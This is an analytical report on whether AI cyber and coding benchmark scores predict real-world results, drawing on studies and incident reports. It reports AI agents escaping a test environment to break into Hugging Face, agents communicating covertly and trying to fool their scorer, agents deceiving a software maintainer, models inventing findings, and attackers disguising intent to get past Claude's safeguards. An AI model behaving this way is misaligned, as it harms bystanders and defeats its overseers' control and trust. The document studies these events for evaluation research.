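A model can pass a CyberGym task without reproducing the intended flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited every task and found that the description, patch or program versions were inconsistent in 22.4% of them. GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when a pass required triggering the intended flaw. Where the task materials were consistent, 3.7% of passes came from a different flaw; a calculation from their counts gives about 21% for the inconsistent tasks. An AI model helped make these judgements, which Ding and Wu say still need independent validation.

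For safety purposes, the error is less serious than it looks, because a model that triggers the wrong flaw has still found a real one. A correct answer can also fail by crashing both versions, because the "repaired" program seems to keep some of the original flaw in 217 tasks.

### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results from a cyber range called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of the results, groups the steps into nine milestones to give models credit for partial progress.

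AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two models whose weights anyone can download.

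| Model | Self-contained tasks | The Last Ones: average progress | The Last Ones: attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Close to Mythos Preview on apprentice-level tasks | 16 of 32 steps | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 73% on expert-level tasks | 22 of 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved five of the six longest tasks every time | – | 3 of 10 |
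| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | About as far as Opus 4.5 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Less far than Sonnet 4.5 | – |

A dash marks a figure that these posts don't give.

The easier self-contained tasks could no longer separate the leading models. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, and UC Today reports that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored in the same range. On The Last Ones, however, Mythos Preview got six steps further than the next best model, Opus 4.6.

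High scores on short tasks also left a lot of doubt about whether a model would finish the long one, the range. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest self-contained tasks on every attempt, and each would take experts at least eight hours. But it finished the range in only six of ten attempts at best.

Some of this gap arises because small differences in success per step compound over many steps. If a model completes each step independently with probability $p$, it finishes all 32 with probability $p^{32}$. Finishing three attempts in ten corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and six in ten to about 98.4%. So a gain of about two percentage points on each step would double the completion rate. AISI would need roughly 900 attempts per model at single-step tests to tell those two per-step rates apart reliably. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them,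 so this is only a rough guide.

The average number of steps can mislead too. Mythos Preview's average of 22 in April includes three complete runs. The other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos Preview improved mainly by sometimes completing every step.

Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap as wide as six to three would still occur by chance about 37% of the time.

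GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both ranked lower on the cyber range than on self-contained tasks. A regulator who looked only at the short tasks would have judged GLM-5.2 equal to a leading model released four months earlier, but on the range the gap was nearly seven months. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

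AISI concludes from the range results that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. AISI says it can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

The results also depend on spending. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford many failed attempts at any of these prices.

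A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts. A month later, the newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

As of late November 2026, AISI had listed no newer blog post devoted to The Last Ones. In July, it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may reflect shortcuts that wouldn't exist on a real network. In May, it said it was adding active defences to its ranges, which should make them harder and more informative.

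### Agents and professionals on a university network

Real networks are messier than a 20-machine cyber range. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares how well ten professionals and several AI agents found flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

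Lin and colleagues also built ARTEMIS, a scaffold (software that directs one or more models through a task). They tested one version with GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. The participants' scores depended on how severe and how technically difficult their findings were.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings. It would have come third by number of valid findings alone, behind two professionals with 13 each. The GPT-5 version had six valid findings and outscored five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

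The agents raised false alarms far more often than the professionals did. Going by the published percentages, two of the professionals' 71 reports were invalid, compared with seven of 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS and seven of 19 from the simpler agents. Someone has to investigate each false report, so counting findings without giving the false-alarm rate makes an agent look more useful than it is.

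ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the mixture, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional. These figures exclude the cost of the people who kept the experiment safe. A researcher watched every agent the whole time, ready to stop it, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the network.

Lin and colleagues also report scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, for three of the combinations of model and scaffold used in the trial, which allows a direct comparison between the benchmark and the trial. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% on Cybench and a simpler scaffold called CyAgent scored 45.9%, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent scored 19.4. A developer who compared the scaffolds only on capture-the-flag tasks would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

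A follow-up experiment suggests that ARTEMIS missed flaws mostly because it didn't notice what to pursue, and much less because it couldn't carry out the attack. The team picked four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength. It found each flaw at least once. Capture-the-flag tasks barely test the ability to notice what to pursue, because they reveal that a small target contains a flaw, which is already the most important hint.

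Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because they refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and had no refusals. So a score of zero on a live network can result from a safeguard that an attacker would get around by running the same model with different software.

The university trial was easier than a real attack in that the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. It was harder in that it allowed only ten hours, while most professional tests last one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues had too few participants for useful statistical tests.

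### Flaws that maintainers confirmed

Testing models on current software provides a different check, because the software's maintainers must decide whether a reported flaw is real. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without telling the models what to look for. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven separate, previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 such flaws, four of which GPT-4.1 had also found.

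GPT-5 also had the higher CyberGym score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". Two models are too few to support that conclusion, because a random ranking would put them in the right order half the time. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, so part of its lead may come from doing more work per program. The setting greatly affects its CyberGym score. GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning, below Claude Sonnet 4 at 17.9%, and 22.0% with high reasoning on a subset of the tasks.

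The largest counts came from Firefox in 2026. According to Mozilla, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports the 271 alongside a record 423 security fixes in April.

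Part of this twelvefold increase may be due to Mozilla's team rather than the model's ability. The team had been working on the problem around the clock since February and had presumably become better at it. The flaws may also have been less serious on average. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory lists more than 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and credits only three to Claude, which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. This inference isn't certain, because one entry can cover several flaws.

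False reports had been the main complaint about AI in this work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop" that took little effort to produce but a lot to check. The newer agents build and run a test for each suspected flaw before they report it. This probably explains much of the improvement, which is again partly due to the scaffold.

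The same model did much worse on curl, a data-transfer library that many people had already examined closely, some with AI tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it had found anything more advanced than earlier tools had. No single score for the model could have predicted both this result and the earlier 271, so the difference must come mostly from the target and how hard people had already searched it.

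Epoch AI also compared cyber test scores with the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. On an index combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, soon after the model came out.

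The two jumps coincide, but Epoch AI doesn't treat the second as proof of the first. Anthropic's programme for securing software with Mythos Preview offered up to $100 million in credits, so organisations were suddenly searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it, so this shows less than it seems to.)

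Another mismatch is that most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model exploits a flaw, while the vulnerability counts measure how many flaws people found. Epoch AI considers the evidence strong for a large advance in exploiting flaws but unclear for a large advance in finding them. Leading models already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

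Bug bounties, which organisations pay to outsiders who report flaws, could help here because they put a price on each flaw. BountyBench, a benchmark built on them, reports results in dollars. Lin and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that leading models scored around 50% or below on its detection task. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which describes a larger benchmark covering everything from finding a flaw to repairing it, points out as a limitation that BountyBench has only 40 tasks, because people had to prepare each one by hand. With 40 tasks, a score of 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The tasks also use flaws that someone had already found, so there is always something for a model to find, whereas in a live bounty programme it would often search and find nothing.

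### Tests on government systems

Two UK exercises give a better idea of the human effort involved. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes how staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of AISI's research platform. The attacker was meant to have an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that such a researcher shouldn't see.

The models found several serious problems that nobody at AISI had known about. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data, using under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000.

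AISI tried three approaches: asking a model to review the source code, letting an agent work by itself, and having a security researcher direct the model. Reviewing the code took the least effort to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But it took the most human time overall, because many reports were exaggerated or wrong and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. Tokens cost less than this human time. Both the autonomous agent and the human-directed model found the important flaw.

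Unlike The Last Ones, this exercise included detection systems, because the copy had the same ones as the real platform. A basic commercial system raised no alarm about the autonomous agent, but a more advanced one flagged some of its behaviour as suspicious. Defence also requires responding to what is detected, and AISI describes no defenders who tried to stop the agent.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which officials used AI to search the government's public code for weaknesses. The sessions produced 407 findings across nine organisations for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were serious and previously unknown, but staff already knew about others and had measures in place against them. The £32 doesn't include the officials' time, and in at least one team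 a person checked every line by hand.

DSIT and NCSC warn that a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily find and fix real vulnerabilities. They published no results for individual models, so their exercise can't show how often high-scoring models do. AISI ran several models against the same target, so individual results would have been useful, but it reported only that all of them found something worth fixing.

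### Comparing scores and results model by model

Only three of these real targets have results from at least two models or scaffolds that also have published scores on a common test.

| Real target | Model and scaffold | Test score | Result on the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| University network | GPT-5 with ARTEMIS | Cybench 48.6% | 53.2 points, 6 valid findings |
| University network | GPT-5 with CyAgent | Cybench 45.9% | 19.4 points, 4 valid findings |
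| University network | Claude Sonnet 4 with CyAgent | Cybench 35% | 23.6 points, 4 valid findings |
| 431 open-source projects | GPT-4.1 | CyberGym 9.4% | 7 new flaws |
| 431 open-source projects | GPT-5, high reasoning | CyberGym 22.0% | 22 new flaws |
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones, 16 of 32 steps | 22 security fixes |
| Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones, 22 of 32 steps | 271 security fixes |

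The version of Mythos Preview that Mozilla used may not be exactly the one that AISI tested in April.

Models can be meaningfully ranked only on the same target, which leaves five pairs to compare. In four of them, the model with the higher test score also had the better real result. In the fifth, which used CyAgent on the university network, GPT-5 had the higher Cybench score but Claude Sonnet 4 had the better result, although each had four valid findings. Chance alone would produce at least four matches in five about 19% of the time, and even that figure overstates the evidence because three of the pairs share the same runs. This leaves three independent comparisons, from three studies, and in at least two of them the higher-scoring model probably also received more effort.

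Test scores don't reliably predict the size of the results on real software. A 2.7-point gap on Cybench corresponded to a nearly threefold difference in points on the network. For Firefox, 1.4 times as many steps on the range corresponded to 12 times as many fixes. The ratios were closer on CyberGym, where GPT-5 scored 2.3 times as high as GPT-4.1 and found 3.1 times as many new flaws. Absolute levels don't carry over either. GPT-5 reproduced 22% of the known flaws it tried, but found only 22 new ones when it searched 1,748 programs in the open-source projects.

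The GPT-4.1 row is the most telling for inability arguments. The model scored only 9.4% but found seven flaws in real software. A developer might have cited that score as evidence that it couldn't find any. A low average on a hard benchmark can't rule out the ability that the benchmark measures, because an attacker with thousands of programs to try needs only a few successes. This result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, since finding a flaw is a long way from causing serious harm with it.

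In a fairer comparison, researchers would give several models the same old version of a program and the same token budget, and maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers could also count how many of the flaws fixed since then each model missed. They would have to use models whose training data ended before the fixes came out. The tokens would be affordable at the prices above, and the main constraint would probably be the maintainers' time.

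### Trials with human participants

None of these results measures uplift. The university trial compared people against agents, and AISI's exercise paired a researcher with a model but had no researcher working without one for comparison.

One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had worked on cyber uplift trials, but few seem to have been published. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a related trial on defence, which tests whether AI helps software developers repair vulnerabilities under time pressure. The trial recruits freelance developers instead of security experts and uses two training exercises to screen out people who lack basic skills. Each participant works both with and without AI, so a sample of 60 should be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The same design would suit a trial of novices on a cyber range, which would not need a laboratory or dangerous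 materials.

Such a trial matters most for the claim in Goemans and colleagues' template that a model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice. If an agent can finish an attack alone, its user may need very little skill, so a trial would add less. An agent's failure alone doesn't settle the claim, because a person who can give even a little direction may get much more out of a model than it achieves by itself. ARTEMIS, for example, missed four flaws when working alone but found all of them with hints.

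## Using observed misuse and incidents as a check

Authorized tests on real software leave out people who mean harm and models that act outside their instructions. Real incidents include both, so investigators can in principle use them to check a proxy score against actual harm. But investigators rarely know how many attempts came before an incident, so they can easily misread both a single incident and a long period without one.

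### What one success or no successes can show

One confirmed success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of that attempt, but it is weak evidence of how often attempts succeed. One success in 30 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17% (a 95% interval), and one success in an unknown number of attempts is consistent with almost any rate. A novice may also fail with the released product even if a skilled team succeeded with the model, or an agent succeeded with its safeguards off.

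An absence of successes is harder to interpret. Suppose investigators know of $n$ attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and investigators notice a success with probability $d$. The chance that they see no successes is $(1-pd)^n$. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

With 30 known attempts and perfect detection, the limit is 9.5%. If investigators would notice only half of all successes, it rises to 19%.

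| Known attempts, no success seen | Every success detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% | No limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so thirty failures by careless amateurs would not put the same limit on a competent group's chance of success.

Public records rarely include $n$ or $d$. The malware library Malpedia attaches 37 threat-group codes to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but these cover only groups the company caught and don't show how many attempts were made. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That total also lacks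 a denominator. There seems to be no published count of attempts in biology, so the lack of known AI-assisted attacks can't be used to estimate the success rate.

OpenAI added a similar warning about its own alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### The espionage campaign of 2025

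Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

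This is unusually close to a success rate. If the handful was four, the group compromised 13% of its targets, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 31%. But Anthropic doesn't give the exact number, and it banned the group's accounts as it found them, so the group might otherwise have compromised more targets.

Anthropic says its earlier evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that what stood out was how quickly those capabilities had appeared in real attacks at scale. The evaluations had led Anthropic to expect progress, but a doubling time doesn't predict how many of 30 intrusions will succeed, so the campaign could neither confirm nor contradict it. Anthropic's full account also doesn't name the version of Claude involved, so outsiders can't match the result with a test score.

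Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack or deciding which data to take. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. People also built the software that divided the work among copies of Claude, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's estimate includes that effort.

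Claude's safeguards were active, but the operators disguised the purpose of the work. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. The outcome therefore depended on both the model's ability and its safeguards, whereas developers usually measure ability on a version that rarely refuses.

The model also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its claims. Capture-the-flag scores largely don't reflect this weakness, because a computer rejects a false answer immediately and nobody wastes time on it.

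Anthropic concludes that less experienced and less resourced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks. That may be true, but this group was well resourced and might have broken into the same organisations without AI. The campaign is good evidence that a model can save skilled attackers labour, but it can't show that a model makes novices more capable.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

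In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. They took administrative control of several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first gaining access.

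An internal research model carried out most of the attack, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. Nobody directed the attack, but people had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity in its products.

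The incident shows that the capability existed under those conditions, but what OpenAI's earlier scores had predicted is much less clear. OpenAI says it designed the environment's network controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, but doesn't name the test results behind that understanding. Its agents' behaviour had given a more direct warning. Some tried to get around network limits in early May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert linked to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

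OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the Hugging Face attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. One of the investigators later wrote a personal post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

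The 700 agents shared tools and findings, so they should not be counted as 700 separate attempts. Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A benchmark that scores agents one at a time would miss this ability. If it reported an average, it would also understate the danger, because at most a few per cent of the agents launched took part.

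The benchmark scores could have been wrong, because an impossible task lowers a model's score regardless of its ability and successful cheating raises it. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents had found a way to get passing marks without doing the tasks, but that the agents didn't trust it because they expected a check that OpenAI had not built.

### The institute's runs on the live internet

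Two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, AISI had an incident in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access, so they could reach the outside world without having to escape. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer.

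The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. These outcomes are weak evidence that the models were unable to succeed. Even if all ten runs counted as serious attempts, no successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and were too slow to revisit that judgement. They could have learned from cyber range scores that the models were getting better at hacking, but not that a model would target strangers to solve an exercise.

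Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but people contributed through the set-up. Some prompts misled agents into believing that no permitted solution existed, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing classifiers. Those conditions made the incident possible but don't fully explain it, because 112 runs involved no such action and some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

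AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may behave differently when it knows its targets are real, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Separating ability from the tendency to act

An incident requires both an attempt and a success:

$$P(\text{incident})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

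Capability proxies are meant to predict how often attempts at harm succeed, but the number of incidents also depends on how often attempts are made. For a model acting by itself, the attempt rate reflects its tendency to do something nobody asked for. For misuse, it depends on how many people want to cause harm and how often the model complies. A model that attempts an attack in 1% of runs and succeeds half the time causes as many incidents as one that attempts it in 50% of runs and succeeds 1% of the time, even though a capability test should rank the first far higher.

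AISI's runs give some information about how prone models are to taking unauthorized action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs, which is consistent with a true combined rate of up to about 7%. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is suggestive at best. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what it had left behind. The difference also doesn't show which model is better at hacking.

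Agents with similar abilities can also choose differently. A comment on a forum copy of the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, highlights an agent that recognised the Hugging Face activity as malicious and declined to take part.

The two factors are hard to separate completely because persistence affects both. An agent that keeps trying after ordinary methods fail is more likely to consider a forbidden method and more likely to make it work.

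Researchers can still measure ability and tendency separately. They measure ability by asking a model to carry out an authorized attack and counting its successes. To measure tendency, they give several models the same opportunity to attack without asking them to use it, and compare what they do. AISI calls the second test a significantly harder scientific problem. In September 2026 it ran such a test in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations protect bystanders, but a model that recognizes one may behave better or worse than it would elsewhere.

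### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

Companies can report only what they notice, and they notice less than one might expect. OpenAI had extensive records of its agents' activity. Yet on 17 July, four days after the intrusion ended, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, after an alert about separate activity on its systems. Companies presumably notice less when an attacker is trying to hide, and even less when the attacker runs a downloaded model that no company monitors.

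Safeguards also distort the sample. A filter that blocks most requests keeps the number of incidents low however capable the model is, and it may drive determined attackers to other developers' models. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. It thinks the campaign probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too, but it can't test this with its own data.

Attribution is also hard to check. Anthropic names a state sponsor without publishing its evidence, and it has no control group for estimating what the attackers would have achieved without the model.

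Early accounts of a motive can also be wrong. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

Developers have reasons to play down a failure of control, and sometimes to play up a model's power. Outside review helps, but OpenAI decided which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also say they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, although they stand by their findings. There were also so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

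### What a usable incident record would contain

To check a proxy against incidents, researchers would need records that include:

- the exact model version, its tools and settings, and the proxy scores it had received before the incident;
- a definition of an attempt and a count of all attempts, including failures and ones that someone stopped;
- the number of comparable runs or sessions in which nothing happened;
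- which safeguards were active at each stage;
- what people contributed, including any software they built, and what they could probably have done without the model;
- confirmation of the outcome from the victim or another outside party;
- how investigators found the case, and what share of similar cases they would expect to find.

The last item is the hardest to supply, but a developer can estimate it by planting realistic simulated attacks among ordinary sessions and counting how many the monitoring staff notice. Another way is to compare two independent lists of real cases. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 attacks, victims separately identify 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Monitoring caught 10 of the 20 that victims found, so it detects about 50% of attacks, and the true total is about 80. Conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both lists, so this method will usually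 overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the total.

AISI's runs come closest to meeting these requirements, because AISI knows the number of runs, the models and the conditions, and its staff reviewed every run. But its public post doesn't compare the incidents with earlier scores for the same models. The espionage campaign is much closer to the misuse that safety policies address, but its record lacks the model version, the exact number of successes and any estimate of detection.

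Outsiders also need enough access to check what a developer reports. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then rerun a model in the same situation many times to estimate how often it makes the same attempt, which they can't learn from the record of a single incident.

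## Comparing coding and AI research scores with real work

An AI system that did most of the work of building its successor could produce new models faster than its developer could check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models might then become more frequent with each generation, until people lose control. Developers judge how close AI systems are to building their successors partly from coding and research tests. These scores stand in for how much AI speeds up AI development in practice. Using AI for this work is legal, and AI companies already do it every day, but it is hard to measure how much faster the work goes as a result.

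The best-known proxy is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. A developer who uses a model with a 12-hour horizon won't necessarily save 12 hours, or any time.

### Developers working with and without AI

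METR tested this directly in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

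Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. That estimate is equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, about 50% higher than the actual figure of 0.84.

Leading models at the time could independently solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. But they didn't save time for people who already knew their projects well.

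Task selection may explain part of the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more. The slowdown therefore applies to the kind of well-defined task that people were willing to submit, and to tools that are now well over a year old.

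The follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR reports these figures as "speedups" of −18% and −4%, which are easy to misread as slowdowns. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, although it went from a slowdown to a speedup.

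METR considers the new data unreliable because bias in which tasks were selected had become much worse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

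Most of these problems hide the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. A developer who compared these estimates with benchmark scores could easily attribute the whole gap to inflated scores, when the trial caused part of it. The problem will probably get worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

METR is considering several new trial designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also stop them from choosing tasks selectively, but it would put off even more of the keenest AI users and make the trial less likely to detect a real effect.

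### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a code change (a patch) to fix it. Automated tests score the patch. In the project itself, a maintainer would have to read the patch and agree to merge it.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. A model whose patches were approved as often as the human ones would therefore score 100%.

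After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the true human approval rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation, the gap across that range would be between 16 and 30 points, so the adjustment alone is unlikely to have produced it.

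Some of the patches that passed the automated tests didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and many worked but fell short of the project's standards for clear, consistent code. GPT-5 was noticeably worse at meeting those standards than Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its approval rate was hardly any higher. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is more useful to the people who run the project.

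Tests can also fail correct work, and OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too strict. METR found one such error in a check of 27 problems, then assumed that the error rate was zero. The check was too small to rule out a rate of nearly 20%, which would make the gap smaller.

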